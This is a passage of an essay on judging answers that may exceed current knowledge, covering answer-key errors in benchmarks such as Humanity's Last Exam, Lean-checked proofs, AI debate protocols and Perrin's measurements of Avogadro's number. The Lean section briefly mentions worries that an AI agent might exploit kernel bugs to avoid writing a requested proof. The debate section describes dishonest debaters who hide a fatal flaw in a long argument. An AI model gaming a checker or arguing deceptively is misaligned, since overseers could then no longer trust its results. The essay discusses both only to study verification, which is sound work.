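| Chance that an answer that passed is right | 7% | 94% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 0.1% | 17% |

A right claim is 16 times as likely as a wrong one to pass this review (80% against 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 16. Odds of 1 to 199 become 16 to 199, and even odds become 16 to 1. For a pass to raise odds of 1 to 199 to even, the reviewers would have to accept only 0.4% of wrong claims instead of 5%, while still accepting 80% of right ones.

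A claim with a 7% chance of being right may be worth testing even though it doesn't belong in a textbook. If a test costs one unit of money and a confirmed discovery is worth 50, testing claims that have passed review returns an average of 3.7 units for each unit spent, while testing unreviewed claims returns a quarter of a unit. So the rule can set a strict standard for what counts as established and still allow Rubens to measure at longer wavelengths.

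The base rate is the weak point of the calculation. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and no archive holds a complete set of rejected claims from which to calculate the real figure. A judge also has to decide which group of claims the new one belongs to. When Planck and his three colleagues recommended Einstein to the Prussian Academy in 1913, they could have treated the light quantum as another proposal from a man who was usually right, or as another attack on the wave theory of light, which had survived every earlier attack. Bayes' rule gives very different results for the two groups and doesn't determine which one to use.

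The calculation shows that a judge deciding whether to believe an answer should consider who gave it. But a test is supposed to measure how reliable the source is, and graders who gave more credit to systems they already trusted would partly be measuring their own trust. An answer key avoids this problem by treating every system alike, but it also discards information about the source that a sensible reader would use.

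### A scientist who defended his own rejection

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian physician who became a chemist and later a philosopher, had himself been right about a theory before other scientists accepted it. In 1914 he published a theory of adsorption, the collecting of gas on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. He proposed that the surface attracts gas molecules over some distance, so that they form a compressed layer many molecules thick, much as gravity compresses the air near the ground. The American chemist Irving Langmuir soon proposed a rival theory in which the gas forms a layer one molecule thick.

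After moving to Germany, Polanyi defended his theory before leading scientists, including Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. They raised the serious objection that the first layer of gas should screen the attraction from the molecules further out, since physicists then explained the forces between molecules as electrical. Polanyi's theory required the attraction to pass through that layer undiminished. In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain a force between neutral molecules that behaves this way. Polanyi's theory still took many years to be generally accepted. Chemists now use theories of Polanyi's type where gas is weakly held, especially in porous materials, and Langmuir's theory where molecules bind chemically to the surface.

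Polanyi told this story in the journal *Science* in 1963 without asking for looser standards. In a passage Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, he writes that science needs an orthodoxy to keep its methods in order, and that this orthodoxy "can permit only a limited degree of dissent". He accepted the balance scientists had struck between orthodoxy and dissent, and objected only to their denying that it existed. He was disputing Bertrand Russell's statement that science had triumphed by replacing authority with observation and inference. Polanyi thought the authority of scientific opinion was indispensable, though he also called its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". Mars Hill Audio quotes his remark that quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance, and adds that his own discovery had to wait even longer.

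Polanyi's testimony carries weight because he had every reason to resent the rule he was defending, that current knowledge should decide until the evidence changes. His defense fits the years before 1930 better than the years after. Until London's work, the critics were applying the best physics they had. The best physics then supported Polanyi, but many chemists did not change their view. The rule works only if somebody revisits old verdicts when the evidence changes, and few people have a reason to reopen a question they think is closed.

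Polanyi argued that a claim of probability goes beyond the evidence, as a claim of certainty does, and is no easier to justify. He was replying to Russell, who had said that science claims only what is most probable on the evidence. Polanyi's point also applies to the base rate in Bayes' rule. A judge who gives a new claim a 0.5% chance of being true relies on the authority of current opinion as much as one who calls it wrong.

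### What a faulty key does to a score

A judge with an answer key applies current knowledge mechanically, and it is possible to calculate what the key's own errors do to a score. Let *a* be the share of questions a system answers correctly and *r* the share on which the key is correct. (In the first section *r* stood for something else, the rate of false rejections.) Assume that the errors of the system and of the key are independent. The system earns a mark in two situations:

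- It is right and so is the key. This happens on a share *ar* of the questions.
- It is wrong, the key is wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer. If *c* is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, this happens on a share (1 − a)(1 − r)c.

The measured score is therefore

s = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)c.

For open-ended questions, *c* is usually close to zero. For a multiple-choice question with five options, it would be 1/4 if the four wrong options were equally tempting.

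If the key is right on 90% of the questions, a perfect system scores 90% and a system that merely repeats the key scores 100%, as in the first section's example. A third system that is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the key's, scores about 81%. It is as accurate as the system that repeats the key but scores about 19 points lower.

As long as errors are independent, a faulty key compresses the scores but leaves systems in the right order. With *r* at 0.9 and *c* near zero, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.9 points to the score. The order can go wrong once systems share the key's errors. Consider a system that makes five mistakes on the 90 questions with correct reference answers and repeats the key's mistake on eight of the other ten, answering the remaining two correctly. It gets 87 questions right but scores 93, three points more than the perfect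 system. (Mistakes that follow a pattern are easier for a system to learn than random ones, a difference that matters for a later section.)

The formula also gives the chance that the system is right when it and the key disagree. With a 90% accurate key and open answers, a system that is right half the time overall is right in about 9% of disagreements, and one that is right 98% of the time is right in 83% of them. Siding with the key made sense when AI systems were weak, but it now produces mostly false rejections wherever a system has become more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

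A similar calculation shows how much worse a new diagnostic test can look when it is judged against an older, fallible one, the comparison that the FDA's guidance deals with. Suppose 100 patients in a group of 1,000 have an infection. The old test, used as the reference, finds 80 of them and raises no false alarms. The new test finds 95 and raises nine false alarms. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the reference confirms only 76 of the new test's 104 positive results. The other 28 count as false alarms, although 19 of those patients are infected. The new test also misses four infections that the reference found. The new test actually makes 14 errors and the old test makes 20, but the comparison counts 32 errors for the new test and none for the old one.

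### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions on which popular belief is often false, with reference answers backed by reliable sources. The larger models of the time tended to do worse, because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Catching systems that repeat such misconceptions is the best use of current knowledge as a judge. But test makers have long known that their answer keys contain errors. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues hand-checked a sample of MMLU, an older and large multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, for *MMLU-Redux*. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

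An instructive recent case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading AI models, and the organisers rejected it if the models matched the contributor's answer. There were more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed to match the contributor's answer on about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers.

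This filter is a sensible way to find hard questions, but it also raises the proportion with wrong reference answers. Suppose 4% of drafted questions have a wrong reference answer and the models answer 85% of questions correctly. Out of 1,000 drafts, 960 have a correct reference answer, and the models get 144 of those wrong. Nearly all of the 40 faulty questions also pass, because a model that answers one correctly won't match the reference answer. Faulty questions then make up 22% of those that pass. These figures are invented, but the 18% of drafts that pass is close to the ratio of questions forwarded to attempts logged.

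Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but their instructions did not require them to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. When a question takes a specialist hours to answer, a reviewer can judge in five minutes whether it is clear and relevant, but can seldom judge whether the answer is correct.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some of the reference answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers to the text-only questions in those subjects against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the check as a combination of human review and AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted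 directly with peer-reviewed evidence.

The examples include several kinds of fault. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published tables of the Earth's gases leave it out. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The key gave one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that an ampoule should be used at once. A third answer was that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feed on nectar, but the auditors found no good source for this.

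The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Their new review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure for the whole exam was 15.4%. They argued that such rates are normal for tests at this level, and that much of the gap between 18% and 29% came from the rule for flagging a question. If one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate in the subset rose to 25%.

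If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, at least one will object to 14% of correct answers, but a majority will object to fewer than 1%. The organisers therefore had good reason to want more than one dissenter. But a majority rule also overrules a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed. Whether the rule requires one objection or a majority, the figures measure disagreement with the key, and some of the dissenters may have been wrong.

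Errors on this scale hardly mattered when the exam came out, because the best models scored about 8%, but they matter now that models score much higher. If the key is wrong on 15.4% of questions, a perfect system would score about 85%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools, had scored 74.2%. If the model's errors were independent of the key's, its true accuracy would be about 88%, and roughly half of its answers marked wrong would have been correct. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because it would mean either that the system shared the key's errors or that the experts' objections to the key were often mistaken.

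### When repairing the key works

Defenders of answer keys can reasonably reply that keys can be repaired. HLE's organisers ran a public review after its release and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising. FutureHouse published 149 chemistry and biology questions that it considered sound. The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests AI models, lists HLE-Diamond in the company's current index and the original exam among its legacy tests. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, has begun an initiative to audit benchmarks.

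Strong AI systems often provide the first sign that an answer key needs correcting. When a system that is usually right contradicts the key, people recheck the disputed answer, as FutureHouse did. This is efficient because human experts are expensive and most of the key's errors will turn up in these disagreements. But it can also favour the system whose answers prompted the check.

Medical researchers encountered this bias in the 1990s, when new tests that detect the DNA of the bacterium chlamydia seemed to find infections that the older method missed. They gave a third test only to patients on whom the first two disagreed, and then used its results to correct the reference, the practice that the FDA later warned against. Alula Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, argued that this procedure is biased towards the new test. If results can only be positive or negative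 and the first two tests disagree, a third result that contradicts the reference must match the new test's result, so every correction improves the new test's figures.

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, a perfect third test would do little harm. It would confirm 19 of the 28 disputed infections and give the new test 13 errors instead of the actual 14, because both tests missed one infected patient. But if the third test works much like the new one and repeats its nine false alarms, all 28 disputed cases count as infections, and the new test seems to have made only four errors.

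Correcting an AI benchmark can distort a comparison between systems even if every correction is right. Suppose ten of the 100 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. Systems A and B each answer 85 of the other 90 questions correctly. On five of the faulty questions, A is right and B repeats the key's mistake. On the other five, B is right and A repeats the mistake. Both systems are 90% accurate and score 90. The test's makers then recheck only the questions on which A disagreed with the key, and correct the five on which A was right. A's score rises to 95 and B's falls to 85, because B loses the five marks it got for repeating the key's mistakes and still gets no credit for the five questions on which it is right and the key is wrong.

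A better procedure would recheck disagreements from many different systems, together with a random sample of questions on which the systems agree with the key. If experts examine 200 such agreements and find four errors, the makers can estimate that about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, which no review of disagreements could have told them. The experts should also work without knowing which answer came from the key and which from the system, and without reading the system's argument first. Suppose a system is right on 80% of questions, the key on 90%, and reviewers let a fluent explanation talk them into accepting one in five of the mistakes the system makes where the key is correct. That alone adds nearly four points to its score. (Statisticians can also estimate accuracy with no key at all, from the pattern of agreement among several sources, if the errors of those sources are independent.)

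Choosing questions can have the same effect as correcting them. If test makers drop every question on which the leading models disagree with the key, the remaining set will contain fewer errors but will also lack many of the questions those models get wrong. This matters more as scores approach the maximum, because keeping or dropping a few questions can then decide which model ranks first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

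The standard that the repairers use also limits what they can correct. FutureHouse checked HLE against the published literature, which is a sensible way to catch an answer about ampoules that misreads a pharmacy standard, but would also flag a correct answer that was ahead of the literature. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the exam, has a defect category for problems invalidated by later theoretical results. A key can therefore go out of date even if nobody made a mistake when writing it, and its makers can correct it only after the new results are known.

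Repairing the answer key works well for the most common faults, such as misread sources, calculation errors and ambiguous questions, because the knowledge needed to correct them already exists and the key's author failed to use it. It helps much less with an answer like the quantum one. A panel in 1901 that rechecked Planck's figure for the charge of the electron against Thomson's would only have confirmed its own key.

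## The view that an answer can be checked without being known

An answer key can't confirm a correct answer that its writers didn't know, but a judge can sometimes check such an answer without a key. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which a famous list of 1644 had given as prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. According to a later account by Eric Temple Bell, Cole silently worked out the number on the blackboard, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand and got the same result. Finding these factors had taken Cole three years of Sundays, and nobody else in the room had known them, but anyone who could multiply could now see that they were right.

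In computer science, the class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that many questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

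A "no" answer can be harder to check than a "yes" answer. If a driver presents a route through 50 towns and claims it is shorter than 3,000 kilometres, the judge can add up the distances. But if the driver claims that no such route exists, nobody knows of a similarly short piece of evidence that would always prove it.

### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof is usually harder to check than a multiplication. A referee has to follow the argument and fill in the steps the author left out, and may miss a gap. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

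A formal proof leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a language with fixed rules, such as Lean. One rule might allow the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Running this check requires no insight into the theorem.

In 2026 AI systems produced a large number of proofs to be checked by this method. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that these were among about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722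 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones had none, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A kernel would have caught the wrong sign in a fully formalised proof. Still, the withdrawals are weak evidence of a difference between the two groups of papers, because all three trace back to one mistake, and a single mistake would fall among the papers without code more than half the time by chance.

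The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of what formal checking can do. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The work had taken months, but an independently written checker listed in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

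Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could not have followed its 17 million lines in that time, and did not need to. A 940-page draft proof by a human author also appeared on 20 November, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

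Formal checking can also correct human judges. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints or unstated conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had accepted a true theorem because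 of a faulty proof, which a verdict on the theorem alone would not have revealed.

A kernel is itself a program and can contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one to avoid writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless told to. Lean's developers responded with more checkers, including con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics if ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so each program provides some evidence that the other is reliable. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that the software con-leche runs on could still contain bugs, so there is also a version in another programming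 language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed both versions and several other checkers. It would take a remarkable coincidence for all of them to accept the same false step.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

A kernel confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem everyone cares about. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in Lean lets a, b and c be any "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

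Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required a and b to be equal, the statement would still be true, but it would mean only that certain roots of 2 are not fractions, which a student could prove in a few lines. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader could announce a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

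The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib long before there was a proof, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. But Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader who assumed that any result with Lean code had been checked would have been wrong about roughly one in eight. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

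The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. This reasoning is sound for one kind of mistake. If the code defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if the list accidentally included extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and still provable. Somebody should read the 5,600 lines, which is a much smaller job than reading the project's 43 million.

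### Two systems arguing before a judge

Hardly anyone can state a question about medicine or economic policy in Lean. For such questions, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

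A dispute over a sum shows how debate could help a weak judge. Suppose a ledger has eight entries: 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 2. They add up to 30, but one debater, Alice, claims 31. The judge is too busy to add them up and asks Alice for the total of each half. Her two totals must add up to 31, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. The judge then asks Alice to split that half in the same way, and so on until the dispute is about a single entry, which the judge can check in the ledger.

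| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True figures | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight entries make 31 | 17 + 14 | 17 + 13 | The last four |
| 2 | The last four make 14 | 5 + 9 | 5 + 8 | The last two |
| 3 | The last two make 9 | 6 + 3 | 6 + 2 | The eighth entry |

The judge looks up the eighth entry, sees a 2 and not a 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth, she could have given the true total of every part, and any entry Bob disputed would have matched what she said.

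Each round halves the disputed part, so the number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the ledger. A ledger with 1,048,576 entries takes 20 rounds, and the judge does 20 additions and looks up one entry. A judge who picked 20 entries at random would have about one chance in 52,000 of finding a single false one. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a very large limit, where the judge only has to test one number at the end.

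They also show that a judge who can check one piece of evidence can settle the questions in NP. If an opponent may reply to the evidence, the judge can settle harder questions, and each further reply extends the range. When the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A beginner can't say whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

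The result requires that the judge can see the decisive fact at the end, as with the entry in the ledger. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin shows heads if neither side reveals the coin. A debate before the panel of 1899 about the spectrum of a hot oven would have depended on a measurement at long wavelengths that nobody had made yet. The result also requires the debaters to play perfectly, which real systems don't.

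### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise when debaters have limits. They had run debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had fixed several weaknesses in the rules. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and the honest debater could not find the error despite knowing that the conclusion was false.

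Their simplest illustration, slightly simplified here, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody had found. The honest debater knows that it is not prime, because quick tests can prove this without producing a factor. (Édouard Lucas had proved the same about 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1876, long before Cole's talk.) The dishonest debater argues that it is prime, claiming that it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, in about a thousand rounds. The method that exposed Alice's false total fails here because Bob would need to be able to factor the number to use it.

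Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn that factoring is hard and discount an argument that relies on it, so they don't expect this particular trick to work. Their physics questions worried them more, since there they found no reliable way to tell a dishonest argument of this kind from an honest one. Both arguments are long, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct in both. If one of an argument's thousand steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

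They concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify with the computing power they have. This excludes much real expertise, because an expert may be rightly confident from long experience without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Prover-estimator debate, a reply from 2025, changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge any probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. With RSA-2048, the estimator could answer 50% for each of the two ranges. To win, the dishonest prover would have to show that one of these figures is wrong, so it would now need to know where the factor is.

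Under this protocol, an honest debater can provably win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't overturn the conclusion. Many true claims may have no stable argument, for example those that rest on a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong. A judge using this protocol would be well protected against accepting false answers but might still reject true ones, which could easily include answers ahead of current knowledge.

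### Predictions that could have failed

A scientific theory makes claims about the world, so a judge can't establish it by checking its logic alone. A kernel could confirm that Planck's formula follows from his assumptions about energy, but not that the radiation from a real oven fits it. The scientific counterpart of Cole's multiplication is a prediction that would almost certainly fail if the theory were false.

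The best-known example is from 1818, when the engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition of the French Academy of Sciences with a wave theory of how light bends around obstacles. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, believed that light consists of particles. He worked through Fresnel's equations and found a consequence that seemed absurd: the shadow of a small round disc should have a spot at its centre as bright as if the disc were not there. The centre is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so waves coming round the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce each other. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment with a metal disc two millimetres wide and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

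Poisson was a hostile judge who never fully accepted the wave theory, but he could work out a test for it without believing it. Fresnel had not calculated the spot himself, so he could not have adjusted his theory to produce it.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly such a result can support a theory. Suppose the spot was certain to appear if Fresnel was right and had a 1% chance of appearing if he was wrong. Seeing it multiplies the odds in his favour by 100, whereas passing the careful review in the previous section multiplied them by 16. A judge who had given the theory a 0.5% chance would now give it about 33%. A second such success, if independent of the first, would raise that to 98%.

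The philosopher Karl Popper made predictions of this kind central to his account of science. He held that a theory is scientific because it rules things out, and that agreement with observation counts in its favour only if the observation could have gone against it. He was impressed that Einstein's theory of gravity had risked refutation in 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. He contrasted it with psychoanalytic theories that seemed able to explain whatever a patient did. But Popper would have rejected the calculation in the last paragraph, because he held that surviving severe tests never makes a theory probable, only better tested than its rivals. His account therefore gives little guidance to a judge who has to decide whether to act on an answer.

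### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a difficulty with refutation in a 1906 book, before Popper wrote. He argued that physicists never test a theory by itself, because they also need assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings to get a prediction. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, Kaufmann's measurements of electrons seemed to refute relativity, but the fault was in the experiment.

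The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice had to decide which assumption was wrong when a planet departed from its predicted orbit. With Uranus, he kept Newton's law of gravity and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and the discovery of Neptune proved him right. In 1859 he found that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and with equally good reasoning he again proposed an unknown planet, which came to be called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist. This time Newton's law was wrong, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915.

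A judge can at least work out where the blame probably lies. Suppose a theory has a 90% chance of being true and the assumptions behind the test have a 60% chance, independently of each other, and that the prediction succeeds only if both are right. After a failure, the chance that the theory is true is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78.

The theory's probability has fallen only a little. If the theory instead starts at 50% and the assumptions at 95%, because somebody has tested the instruments separately, the same failure reduces the theory's probability to about 5%. Failed predictions are therefore informative when the rest of the experiment is already trustworthy, but at the limit of current knowledge it often isn't.

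The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to keep what was right in Popper's account while accepting Duhem's point. He said that scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, and that they are entitled to as long as the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. Proposing Neptune was such a change. Edmond Halley also used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A research programme degenerates when its defenders only patch it to fit results they already know. This standard's weakness is that it can take decades to apply. In 1860 nobody could have said that Vulcan was a mere patch, because it was a testable prediction.

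### Tests that an empty theory can pass

A successful prediction is weak evidence for a theory if a theory with no content could have made it too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with closure, a test that researchers use for simplified models of complicated systems. A model passes if the few quantities it contains are enough to predict their own future values. For example, a good weather model should be able to predict tomorrow's pressure from today's pressure and wind without tracking every molecule.

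The paper's counterexample is a model that replaces every state of the system with the number zero. It predicts that tomorrow's value will be zero, which is always correct because the model leaves out everything that could change. This constant reduction passed the closure test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems from a public collection. It failed on the other five only because the computer ran into an undefined calculation, so those failures don't show that the test works. More data would not have helped, because the model's predictions of its own values are always correct.

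A second test rejected the constant reduction on all 129 systems. It checks how well the simplified model can reconstruct measurable quantities that the researchers chose beforehand. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, a constant one scores zero or less, and the pass mark is 0.5. On 24 artificial systems whose correct simplification the researchers knew, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 empty models. The two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct ones. When a program had to estimate the simplifications from data, however, only 17 of 24 passed, and on the public collection the program found no acceptable simplification. The experiment therefore shows that the two tests together can reject empty models, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would recognise a real discovery.

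Predicting new experiments is a harder test, but a judge still learns more about the predictions than about the theory behind them. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) had nine language models investigate 80 simulated systems with a limited budget for experiments. Each model then submitted a small program as its theory of the system, which was scored only on experiments the model had never seen, including new interventions and much longer runs. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true one. Some of these may be the same law in another form, but 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Similarly, Fresnel's equations gave the right answer about the bright spot in 1819, although his theory explained light as vibrations of an ether that does not exist.

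## The view that agreement between independent sources reveals the truth

More than one theory can fit a single phenomenon, as Fresnel's case shows, but when sources that have little in common agree, their agreement is harder to explain if they are wrong. If several witnesses who have never met tell the same detailed story, it is probably true. This kind of argument helped persuade physicists and chemists that atoms exist.

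### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In 1899 some leading scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base chemistry on energy instead. If matter consists of molecules, there must be a definite number of them in 2 grams of hydrogen or 18 grams of water. This is Avogadro's number, N, and its modern value is 60.2 × 10²². If molecules did not exist, there would be no obvious reason for different ways of calculating N to give the same result.

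The French physicist Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. He reasoned that if molecules are knocking the grains about, the grains should behave like very large molecules and thin out with height, as air does. The number of grains at height h should be

n = n₀ e^(−Nmgh/RT),

where n₀ is the number at the bottom, m is the mass of a grain minus that of the liquid it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure everything in the formula except N. He prepared grains of equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, and in one series their number fell by about half with every 30 micrometres of height. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, reports that by October 1908 Perrin had used some 13,000 grains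 in three series of experiments, each with a different size of grain, and that all three gave 70.5 × 10²².

The result could easily have been very different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, N would have been infinite if all the grains had sunk to the bottom, and zero if they had spread evenly through the liquid.

Radioactivity gave a value by a completely different method. A gram of radium shoots out 34 billion helium atoms per second, which Rutherford and Geiger had counted one by one. In a year it produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium. Since the standard amount of a gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres,

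N = (3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 86,400 × 365) × 22,400 / 0.039 ≈ 62 × 10²².

Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, collected values from many such phenomena. His 1913 book, translated as *Atoms*, has an updated list of thirteen. The table compares some of these values, in units of 10²².

| Phenomenon | Value in 1909 | Value in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 60 | 62 |
| Brownian grains: distribution by height | 70.5 | 68.3 |
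| Brownian grains: distance moved | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Brownian grains: rotation | 65 | 65 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 30 to 150 | 60 (marked as doubtful) |
| Heat radiation from an oven | 60 to 80 | 64 |
| Electric charge carried by radium's rays | 62 | 62.5 |
| Helium produced by radioactive elements | 71 | 64 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 70.5 | 71 |

Perrin concluded that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Poincaré, long undecided, declared in 1912 that the chemist's atom was now a reality, and he found the agreement between such different methods especially convincing. Duhem was never convinced. The agreement probably mattered less to Ostwald than to Poincaré, because Ostwald announced his change of mind in a preface dated November 1908, before Perrin had published his table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,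 Ostwald was persuaded because Perrin's calculation used only the central assumptions of the molecular theory, with none added to make it work.

### How independent the methods were

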